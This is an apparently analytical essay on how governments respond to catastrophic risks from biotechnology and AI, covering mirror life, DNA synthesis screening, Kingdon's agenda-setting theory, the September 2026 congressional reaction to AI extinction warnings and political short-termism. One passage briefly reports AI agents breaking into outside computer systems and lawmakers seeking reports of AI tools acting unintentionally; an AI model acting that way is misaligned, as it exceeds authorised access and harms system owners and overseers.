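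In late 2026, American rules are still in transition. The 2025 suspensions stay in force until the review body exists and agencies have issued guidance, which the policy required by mid-November. Universities have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. NIH is also rewriting its original guidelines, almost fifty years after introducing them. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them from recombinant DNA to all biohazards, including natural pathogens, while cutting paperwork for low-risk work. The draft would still bind only institutions that NIH supports.

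The July policy shows fairly clearly that its drafters feared harm within the next few months. Its example of a serious consequence for public health is a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly. It also defines "potential" to exclude experiments whose bad outcome experts would consider technically possible but highly unlikely.

This approach is sensible for ordinary laboratory safety because it avoids excessive paperwork, but it leaves out much that would concern someone worried about global catastrophe. An experiment with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 100 million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths. Yet the same policy also contains the best evidence that officials sometimes act against an unlikely but enormous danger.

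### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, as gloves are. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Mirror life would be an organism in which every such molecule had the opposite form. No such organism exists, and evolution could not produce one by small steps, but scientists might eventually build one, probably starting with a bacterium.

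In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that mirror organisms "should not be created" unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, as might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Most antibiotics would probably not work either. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that the result could be lethal infections in people, animals and plants, with no practical way to protect every species at risk.

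WHO estimates that the ability to make a mirror organism is at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of ten to 30 years. Mirror life is therefore an unusually clean test of the harm-prevention view, because there has been no accident or scandal to respond to, and ministers now in office are unlikely to be there when the danger arrives.

In 2019, before the warning about mirror life, the US National Science Foundation gave two universities nearly $4 million towards designing and building mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). The Congressional Research Service briefed Congress on the problem within about six weeks of the warning. British officials held an expert meeting in January 2025 and published the results in June as the UK government's *Mirror life* (2025). The experts wanted regulators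 to treat mirror organisms separately from single mirror molecules, because a ban on both might end research into molecules that could make useful drugs. The UK note is scientific advice and does not set government policy, so Britain reached the second level of the uptake scale, official assessment.

The United States went further in July 2026, when its new policy on high-risk research barred federal funding for the "creation of mirror organisms". The ban is one line in a footnote, but it binds researchers outside the government and puts the United States at the fourth level. It came about nineteen months after the warning, when the ability to create such an organism was probably still decades away. Huxiu reports that no government has yet passed a law against mirror life.

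The ban on mirror organisms required officials to give up very little. Nobody can make a mirror organism now, the foreseeable benefits are small, and many of the scientists best placed to try had already asked everyone not to. The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate that making one within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. Officials also added the ban to a policy they were already writing for other reasons. It would be stronger evidence that governments act to prevent harm if they had written a separate rule or given up something they wanted.

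Researchers also disagree about whether a ban this early is wise. *Mirror Life*, an essay on the website Rogue Scholar, argues that the disasters people predicted from recombinant DNA, then engineered crops, then synthetic cells never came, while the benefits did. It therefore recommends an adaptive approach instead of an outright ban on research.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, reject relying on adaptive rules for mirror life because they expect few reliable warning signs that would allow the rules to change in time. Containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to renounce mirror life even if it suspects others of pursuing it, and to work with China on restraint before rivalry makes cooperation harder.

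The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because the cases differ in how much harm a mistake could do. If recombinant *E. coli* had turned out to be dangerous, the early experiments would probably have harmed a few people, and other researchers would have learned to stop. Trial and error works for hazards like that, but with a self-spreading organism that has no natural enemies, there would be no chance to learn from a first mistake. The sceptics have a point about breadth, since a ban on all mirror chemistry would give up medicines to prevent something that most of that chemistry cannot cause. The American footnote avoids this problem because it covers only organisms.

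### AI-assisted biology and synthetic DNA

General AI models can explain laboratory methods, and specialised ones can propose new proteins or stretches of DNA. A government worried about biological weapons therefore has to decide whether to regulate the software, the laboratory or a step between them. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues at Harvard, treats AI models, biological data and the sale of synthetic DNA as parts of one prevention problem.

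So far, American policy mostly regulates the making of dangerous organisms rather than their design. The July 2026 policy covers anyone who uses federal money to turn a dangerous computer-generated design into a real organism. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including developing models, unless a foreign country or institution on a government list of concern takes part. Instead, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor the field. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", so officials chose monitoring despite recognizing the risk.

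One argument for regulating companies that sell custom DNA is that a design on a computer infects nobody until someone makes it, and these companies are one of the few places where a design becomes a physical thing. Screening means that the seller compares each order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy. A screening rule catches a bad order whether a person or an AI model designed it, and regulators do not have to judge how capable the latest model is.

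In 2002 researchers showed that they could build poliovirus from chemicals, and companies began to develop safeguards soon afterwards. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a "progression of reactive steps" by the government and private firms. Nucleic acid screening was voluntary for most of that period.

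AI then prompted the government to act. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a screening framework, and the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), directed agencies to require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from companies that screen orders. But President Trump rescinded the AI order in January 2025, which removed the framework's legal basis. The May 2025 order on biological research called for a new version within about three months.

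It took eighteen. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports, citing The Washington Post, that in the meantime the White House had cut a biosecurity team that once had about 30 people, and that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The administration had also closed its pandemic preparedness office, which it reopened in the spring of 2026 after an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A White House official said that the government's commitment to the problem was "clear and ongoing". The staffing record suggests that the government responds to outbreaks more than it prepares for them.

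The new policy came out on November 5, 2026, and will take full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls it a clear improvement. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test screening systems, whereas the old framework relied on companies to vouch for themselves. The policy also covers benchtop machines that print DNA in a customer's laboratory. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years.

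Like the guidelines of 1976, it applies only to people who take federal research money. A company that sells only to private customers does not have to screen anyone, and saves money by not doing so. This gives companies that do screen a commercial reason to want a law, and NTI notes that major American suppliers have endorsed one. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the policy's momentum to this industry support, bipartisan concern about national security, and several biosecurity incidents. She also expects American rules to spread screening abroad, because foreign sellers would have to comply to reach American buyers.

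In January 2026, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced a Senate bill that would close the gap. It would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). The sponsors cited genes designed with AI (Reuters, *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA*, 2026). In June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials asked for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The House has a similar bill, but neither has become law.

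### Whether governments would have acted unprompted

Critics of the harm-prevention view can accept this history and still object that governments rarely acted first. Scientists had already stopped the riskiest work before the 1976 guidelines and the 2012 policy, and they had warned against mirror life before governments did. Most of the other rules followed a scandal. This is true even of the strictest American regime, which requires everyone who keeps certain dangerous pathogens to register with the government, whoever pays for the work, and carries criminal penalties. Congress began that system after a man with white supremacist ties obtained plague bacteria by mail in 1995, and tightened it after the anthrax letters of 2001.

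This objection is partly unfair, because a government that listens to experts and then acts is still acting to prevent harm. In 1974 only a handful of biologists understood what recombinant DNA could do, and no civil servant could have raised the alarm before they did. Officials are now learning about AI in the same way. The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI and the White House have held several briefings on biological risk, and officials will naturally learn of many dangers from the companies whose models create them.

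Relying on scientists affects what the rules contain. People who propose limits on their own work tend to choose limits they can accept. Asilomar dealt with containment, which biologists knew how to provide, and left out weapons, which they could do little about. It also left NIH both funding and overseeing the research for decades. Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters want to end that arrangement by creating a separate board to review risky life-science research. The Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* supports their proposal.

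Scandals also affect what rules cover. Congress wrote its pathogen rules after cases of theft and terrorism, so they concentrate on who may hold dangerous material. The White House wrote the 2014 pause after laboratory accidents, and it covered the viruses that people already feared. Governments usually left dangers that had not caused a scandal to voluntary codes, as they did with synthetic DNA for two decades.

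The view is better at explaining why restrictions persist. Since 2014 the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations have each restricted or reviewed gain-of-function research, and the second Trump administration has restricted it most of all, even though the rules slow only American laboratories. Rivalry has also shaped the 2026 policy, which opens with a promise to maintain American leadership in biotechnology and bars funding for research in countries of concern. But rivalry doesn't explain why the government would stop its own virologists from doing experiments that it could have classified and continued.

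The record contains no costly rule on leading companies. The wealth-and-power view predicts that governments will hold back from regulating where safety would mean losing the lead, and in biotechnology, precautionary rules have mainly burdened university scientists with grants, who have little money and nowhere else to go. Firms have faced rules on the products they sell, but far fewer on their private research. The screening bill would not fully settle the matter, since the big DNA suppliers want it, but it would bind every seller in the country before anyone has carried out an attack with synthetic DNA. NTI hopes Congress will pass a combined version early in its next term, which begins in January 2027.

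## The view that events and advocates put technologies on the agenda

The Senate bill on DNA screening has not become law, even though it has sponsors from both parties and the support of the big suppliers it would regulate. This would not surprise people who study agenda-setting, the process by which some problems get officials' attention while others wait. They argue that officials can deal with only a few problems at a time, and that which ones they take up depends a good deal on timing, accident and the persistence of advocates.

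The agenda-setting view is compatible with governments wanting wealth, safety, or both, because it is mostly about when they act. If it is right, we should expect governments to act in bursts after sudden events and do little in between, even when a danger grows steadily.

### Problems, policies and politics

The best-known version of the theory comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who conducted 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three "streams" that flow through government more or less independently.

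The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to think they should address. They learn of these from statistics, complaints about existing programmes and sudden events. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists in agencies, universities, think tanks and congressional offices draft, criticise and revise, often for years. The proposals that survive tend to look workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. The political stream consists of elections, changes of administration, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

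A proposal can exist for a decade before anyone has a problem for it to solve. Kingdon argued that big changes happen when the three streams join, which they do only during brief "policy windows". Some windows open on schedule, as when a law is about to expire, and others open because of a disaster or an election. They may close because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, or because officials try, fail and lose interest. Kingdon called people who wait for a window with a proposal ready "policy entrepreneurs".

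Kingdon also distinguished the "governmental agenda", the subjects officials are paying attention to, from the "decision agenda", the shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on. An event alone can put a subject on the governmental agenda, but the subject usually needs all three streams to reach the decision agenda.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, examined the events themselves in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or shows that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group. The public learns of the event at about the same time as officials do, which stops officials and industry from quietly deciding among themselves what it means.

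Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had argued for some fourteen years over who should pay for oil spills when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, drawing on bills that had been around for most of that time. Hurricanes changed policy less than earthquakes did, partly because seismologists and engineers had organised to lobby for policy changes after each earthquake, and no comparable group did so after hurricanes. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 mostly strengthened existing opinions. Opponents of nuclear power took it as proof that reactors fail, and supporters pointed out that the containment had held.

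To put an issue on the agenda, an event needs people who are ready to use it. It is most effective when its meaning is hard to dispute, as with an oil-covered beach. The main AI episode of 2026 began with a forecast, which is easier to dispute.

### Congress in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The post drew more than 100 million views within days. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up equity by leaving, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that he had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and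 largest stage of building a model.

Colleagues still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years.

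The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already issued this warning in May 2023, when they signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone in Congress could have known for three years what AI developers feared. The difference this time was that a person had given up money to give the warning, and colleagues confirmed it while still employed.

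Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, systems that surpass people at every kind of thinking. Representative Ted Lieu promoted an existing bill, written with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, to require a "kill switch". Moran asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, a special panel for a single subject.

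The people who control the timetable did much less. Solender noted that the House had only four working days left before the November elections, and that Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres. Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). President Trump called the issue a "hoax". The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but didn't know whether it would advance, and several senators said that their party's weekly policy lunch had barely covered AI regulation.

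House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said on September 13 that lawmakers had to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until safeguards had passed (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Johnson instead sent the House home early that week, with no plan to return until after the elections (McDaniel, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, 2026). In the Senate, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for a kill switch that companies would control, and said that anything more before the elections "would be impossible" (Everett and Gold, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026). By the end of the month, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing was a weak one to limit what AI adds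 to household electricity bills, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

Kingdon's theory describes this outcome well. Extinction from AI reached the governmental agenda in about three days but never came close to the decision agenda. Coxon had drawn wide attention to the problem, and Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills already before the two chambers. But no single bill had enough support, which means the specialists had not narrowed down the proposals, and the political stream was closed.

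The reasons Republican leaders gave fit the wealth-and-power view, since Johnson's objection to a moratorium was about China. The harm-prevention view fits less well, because the evidence of danger barely changed between September 7 and September 11, while the number of legislators demanding action rose enormously. Legislators may have learned that people inside the companies meant what they had signed in 2023, but if so, they learned it only because of a viral post.

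One senior Democrat, the ranking member of a committee (its most senior member from the minority party), told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This is one opinion, but ranking members normally become chairs when their party wins a majority, and the Democrats won both chambers in November. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, because its staff would learn about AI and the lawmaker's own staff would not have to. Congress may therefore create a new body on AI partly because some members want to leave the subject to others.

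The episode also shows that it is much easier for lawmakers to ask questions than to legislate, since a letter needs neither a majority nor the president's signature. After AI agents broke into outside computer systems in July and August, Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats wrote in October to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX. They asked for details of the companies' security and for reports of AI tools doing things their designers had not intended, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

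### What persuades legislators

Episodes like this are hard to learn from because we can't observe what would have happened in September without Coxon. Experiments can isolate effects more clearly, though they answer narrower questions. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, essentially all of those in the United States. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages. A message contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as the control, only background about the think tank. Each type had two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics.

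*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes two stories that Schiff and Schiff tested. One was about the contest between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for a webinar or attended it. Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small for them to conclude that stories worked better. The ethical version did as well as the competitive one in both parties.

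These results count against the idea that legislators care about AI only as a source of national advantage. They also suggest that facts have no special influence on legislators in a technical field. Offices in states with little experience of AI legislation responded more, and so did legislatures with more staff. Many of the states that know least about AI have few staff to read emails, which makes them harder to inform.

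But the 28 and 34 percent figures are relative increases in clicks, and an aide can click a link without the legislator ever hearing of it. None of the messages said that AI might kill everyone, so the experiment can't show whether the anonymous Democrat is typical.

Research on other subjects has had roughly similar results. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* bases that conclusion on five randomised trials by the university's researchers, who emailed federal and state lawmakers about drug addiction, sending between about 5,900 and 11,200 messages in each trial. But stories can backfire, as they did with some state legislators in research on childcare spending.

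Talking to legislators in person may influence them more. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described briefing about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on real bills and randomly varying the information they received. Legislators took cues from their best-informed colleagues, so an advocate who briefs a few well-chosen members can influence others who were not briefed. Emails from voters can also change votes. When constituents in New Hampshire wrote to their representatives in favour of smoke-free workplaces, support in key votes rose by an estimated 20 percentage points.

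State legislators' priorities follow those of both their constituents and national politicians, but politically engaged supporters of their own party have more influence than other residents, according to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025). News coverage can also change what the public discusses. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, researchers persuaded 48 mostly small news outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects at randomly chosen times. The stories produced about 13,000 extra Twitter posts on the broad policy area over the following week, equal to about 63 percent of a normal day's discussion. It is less clear whether such discussion reaches legislative committees. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) describes how media scholars and policy scholars have studied agenda-setting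 largely separately.

If public attention matters, advocates have to decide what to tell the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise them not to lead with extinction. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they can rate every message highly.

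Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. Messages about extinction came last overall and ranked only fourth out of six even among people aged 18 to 24, the group with which they did best. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons for extinction's poor showing: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

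A writing exercise may supply the missing personal connection. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an experiment in which people spent about six minutes writing, with an AI system, a personal account of waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to research training. The exercise made a remote policy risk feel closer, but its subject was medical training, which is much easier to picture than extinction.

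*From Catastrophic to Concrete* has four authors. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, and a third works for Blue State, a campaign agency, so the paper's advice to run a different kind of campaign is unsurprising. The test also measured which message people preferred, not whether they then took any action. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs seldom saw this as a reason for political action and thought it was up to them to retrain.

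Eleven months later, a message about extinction drew 100 million views. This does not quite refute the finding, because the survey could not test a message from an insider who had given up shares to send it, and who delivers a warning may matter more than its theme.

Concrete messages also carry a risk for advocates, because voters angry about jobs or electricity prices will want laws about those problems. Electricity was the issue on which Congress came closest to acting in September. Trippenbach and colleagues expect mobilisation over everyday harms to create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. That could happen, since requiring independent testing might serve both purposes, but subsidising household power bills would do nothing about loss of control.

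### Advocates and their money

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations is a well-documented British example of the patience and paid work that Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs need. Sam Hilton describes its history in a chapter of Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021). Two Cambridge students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, set it up in 2017 with help from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. All-party groups are informal groups of members of both houses, with no powers or public funding, and they cover a wide range of subjects. The students later raised £28,000 through the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, two non-profits concerned with threats to humanity's future, and this paid for Hilton to run the group from March 2019.

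Very little happened for most of 2019, because Parliament was occupied with Brexit. The group did research and helped Lord Bird, the founder of *The Big Issue* magazine, draft a bill that would oblige officials to consider future generations. After a new Parliament was elected and covid-19 arrived, the group turned to risk management and asked the House of Lords to set up a committee on it, and the Lords agreed. Between March 2019 and April 2020 the group's membership grew from 23 parliamentarians to 75, at a total cost of £38,000.

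Hilton calls the committee the group's one significant success. He ran the group, so he had reason to think well of its influence, and the pandemic would probably have led to some inquiry into national risks anyway. The advocates' contribution was probably to have a specific request ready when the opportunity came. More than 70 MPs supported their bill, but it did not become law. Hilton also reports that the phrase "future generations" became about two and a half times as common in parliamentary debates after the group began, which is progress at the "mention" level, the first on the uptake scale.

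ControlAI, a London campaign group, sets out a more confrontational programme in *For Strategic Partners*. It wants a legal ban on developing superintelligence until there are adequate safeguards and international agreements. It also asks for compulsory kill switches and limits on AI systems that can improve themselves. The first item on its list is for officials to acknowledge the risk of extinction in public, so the campaign treats public acknowledgement as a step towards regulation.

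Between late 2024 and May 2025, ControlAI's staff briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians. By the group's own account, most knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot, and few had enough staff to follow the subject. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, though Britain has not passed such rules. If this account is right, the main obstacle was that nobody had asked parliamentarians for their support, rather than hostility. However, politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are more open to the subject than those who decline, and signing a statement commits them to little.

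In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics charged that a few rich donors had planted in Washington the idea that AI could cause human extinction. They said this distracted officials from discrimination and surveillance, and favoured licensing rules that would protect the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the same donors.

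Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and that the offices hosting its fellows decided what the fellows worked on. Defenders add that an argument isn't false because of who funded it, and that many prominent people who warn about AI, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, did not need a foundation's money to form their opinions.

Both sides are partly right, and Kingdon's streams help show where. Philanthropic money helped to fill the policy stream by paying for think tanks, fellowships and draft proposals, and in Hilton's case for most of a salary. It explains much less about the problem stream. Coxon's post cost nothing to publish and drew more of Congress to the subject in a week than years of grants had. "Planted" is also too strong a word for the British group, since the students had written their paper and registered the group before any grant paid for staff. In biosecurity,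 Open Philanthropy has funded NTI, which is pressing for DNA screening, and hardly anyone objects, perhaps because the suppliers want the same law.

The AI industry has far more money, and it spends much of it opposing regulation. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new super PAC with more than $100 million to spend. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Trippenbach and colleagues see this super PAC and similar groups as copying the cryptocurrency industry's successful effort to elect friendly legislators. But the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

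There is little direct evidence that lobbying killed the September proposals. Republican leaders gave reasons they had given before, and the president's opposition and a four-day calendar were probably enough to stop any bill. Lobbying may well have mattered earlier, by helping to make opposition to AI rules the normal Republican position.

### From attention to law

The history of biotechnology suggests that attention does not reliably lead to law. Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens within a year of the anthrax letters, which killed five people, but the alarm about recombinant DNA in 1977 led to no law. So far, the situation with AI in 2026 looks more like that of 1977. In both years the harm was still hypothetical and there were many competing bills. But reassuring evidence calmed Congress in 1977, and no comparable finding about AI has done so.

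The American ban on funding mirror organisms fits this view poorly, because officials adopted it without a sudden event or public alarm. Making policy quietly may suit distant dangers better than reacting to a sensation, because it doesn't depend on the public staying frightened. But this approach is much harder to use against an industry worth trillions of dollars.

November's elections changed the political stream, though not necessarily because of AI. Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue all over the country, as quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that it was rarely the headline issue. Their description is probably safer, because Sanders is campaigning for a ban. Public opinion is at least not an obstacle to regulation.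 In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, although that result doesn't show how many would change their vote over the issue.

From January the Democrats will control the committees and can call AI executives to testify. But the president rejects mandatory rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters in a report republished by Claims Journal that the Democrats could also try to attach AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass every year, and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. On Birkland's account, agreeing on one bill before such a crisis would help the Democrats a great deal.

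As a first step, Senate Democrats were debating a select committee on AI in late November, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026). *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues for a committee that covers both chambers and concentrates on the danger of AI that automates its own development. Some members dislike the idea because it would take work from the committees they already sit on. A select committee can usually investigate and recommend but not send a bill to the floor, so the decision would remain with the existing committee chairs. Those chairs may include the Democrat who thinks Coxon is wrong.

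## The view that political institutions neglect the long term

If Congress does create a select committee on AI, the committee will report to politicians many of whom must win another election within two years. Many political scientists and economists think that this sort of pressure makes governments neglect distant or unlikely dangers, however sensible the officials are. Their argument has four premises:

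1. Voters reward help they can see, such as a payment after a flood, more than a disaster that never happens.
2. Officials work to electoral and budget cycles of a few years, so they bear the cost of prevention and their successors get the credit.
3. People who have not been born yet can't vote or lobby.
4. Much of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe goes to other countries.

If these premises are true, governments will spend too little on prevention even when it would pay for itself many times over. Some of the premises have much better evidence than others.

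### Why a sensible politician might not prepare

Richard Posner, an American judge who helped found the economic study of law, published a book on catastrophic risk in 2004. In *The Japanese Catastrophe*, written after the tsunami that struck Japan in March 2011, he gave a simple example of why elected politicians neglect such risks (Posner 2011). In his example, a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, and a politician looks five years ahead. The chance that it happens within those five years is about 4.9 percent, so a politician who does nothing will probably escape blame. Protecting against it requires higher taxes or fewer services, which voters notice immediately.

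Posner thought some precautions cost more than they are worth. If a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, and protection that costs more than that is a waste. But Japan had more than 50 nuclear power plants on its coasts, and he thought it could have afforded stronger containment vessels and a rapid-response force. He was unsure whether politicians' short horizons explained its failure to provide them. He also doubted that voters will demand foresight for their grandchildren's sake, since the elderly cling to benefits that the young pay for.

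Posner had already described other obstacles in Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, a year after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Officials have so much to attend to that they ignore any risk below a fairly high threshold, and people everywhere tend to treat a low probability as zero. A tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century kills 2,500 a year on average, enough to justify substantial spending on sirens and public education, but few governments around the Indian Ocean had paid for either.

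In a chapter of Cargill and John's collection, Tyler John and the philosopher William MacAskill add the problem of broken promises. A voter who pays for a thirty-year programme can't be sure that the next government won't spend the money on something else. It is reasonable to give less weight to benefits that may never arrive, and voters seem to do this. *Why do citizens discount the future* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) reports a public opinion experiment in which people valued delayed policy benefits less, largely because they were uncertain about the long term. Better information and more durable institutions could reduce that uncertainty, but they would help much less if people simply didn't care about the future.

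The premise about future people is the hardest to test, because no country's electorate includes them. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, rightly call them "voiceless and powerless" in present decisions. But this matters less for a catastrophe that could come within a few years, as the Anthropic researchers who alarmed Congress fear, because many of the people at risk can already vote. Many of today's legislators would also still be in office, so the electoral cycle is a weaker excuse for neglecting it.

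### A free-rider example

Suppose a severe pandemic has a 1 percent chance of starting in any year and would cost the world $10 trillion. A network of laboratories that spots outbreaks early could reduce the chance to 0.9 percent for $2 billion a year. The expected saving is 0.1 percent of $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year, which is five times the cost.

Now divide the world into ten equal countries. Each gets a tenth of the benefit, worth $1 billion a year, whoever pays.

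| What happens | One country pays | It gains | Net result for that country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody funds the network | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| It funds the network alone | $2 billion | $1 billion | –$1 billion |
| All ten share the cost | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | +$0.8 billion |
| The other nine share the cost | $0 | $1 billion | +$1 billion |

No country will fund the network alone. All ten would be better off sharing the cost than going without, but each does best if the other nine pay, so without a binding agreement they may all wait. Posner thought rich countries might not act even when they could afford to, because paying would encourage others to free ride.

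Elections make the problem worse. Over a five-year term, the network would lower the chance of a pandemic from about 4.9 percent to about 4.4 percent. A leader who paid for it would have roughly a one in 200 chance of preventing a pandemic while in office, and would never find out if it had worked.

The result depends on the countries being small. A country that received more than a fifth of the benefit could pay for the whole network itself and still gain. Something similar happened with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. American officials had estimated that the United States would gain from cutting these chemicals even if no other country did. The network example also leaves out rivalry. A disease-monitoring network costs about the same whoever else joins, but a country that slows down its AI companies loses more if its competitors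 don't slow theirs.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

In the "tragedy of the commons", people who share a resource, such as a fishery, ruin it because each gains by taking more. Societies often avoid this because people see the catch shrink year by year and agree on limits. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener thinks rare catastrophes are harder to deal with because no gradual, visible decline warns people about them. He suggested the name "tragedy of the uncommons" for them in *Book Reviews* (Wiener 2005), a review of Posner's book and one by the biologist Jared Diamond.

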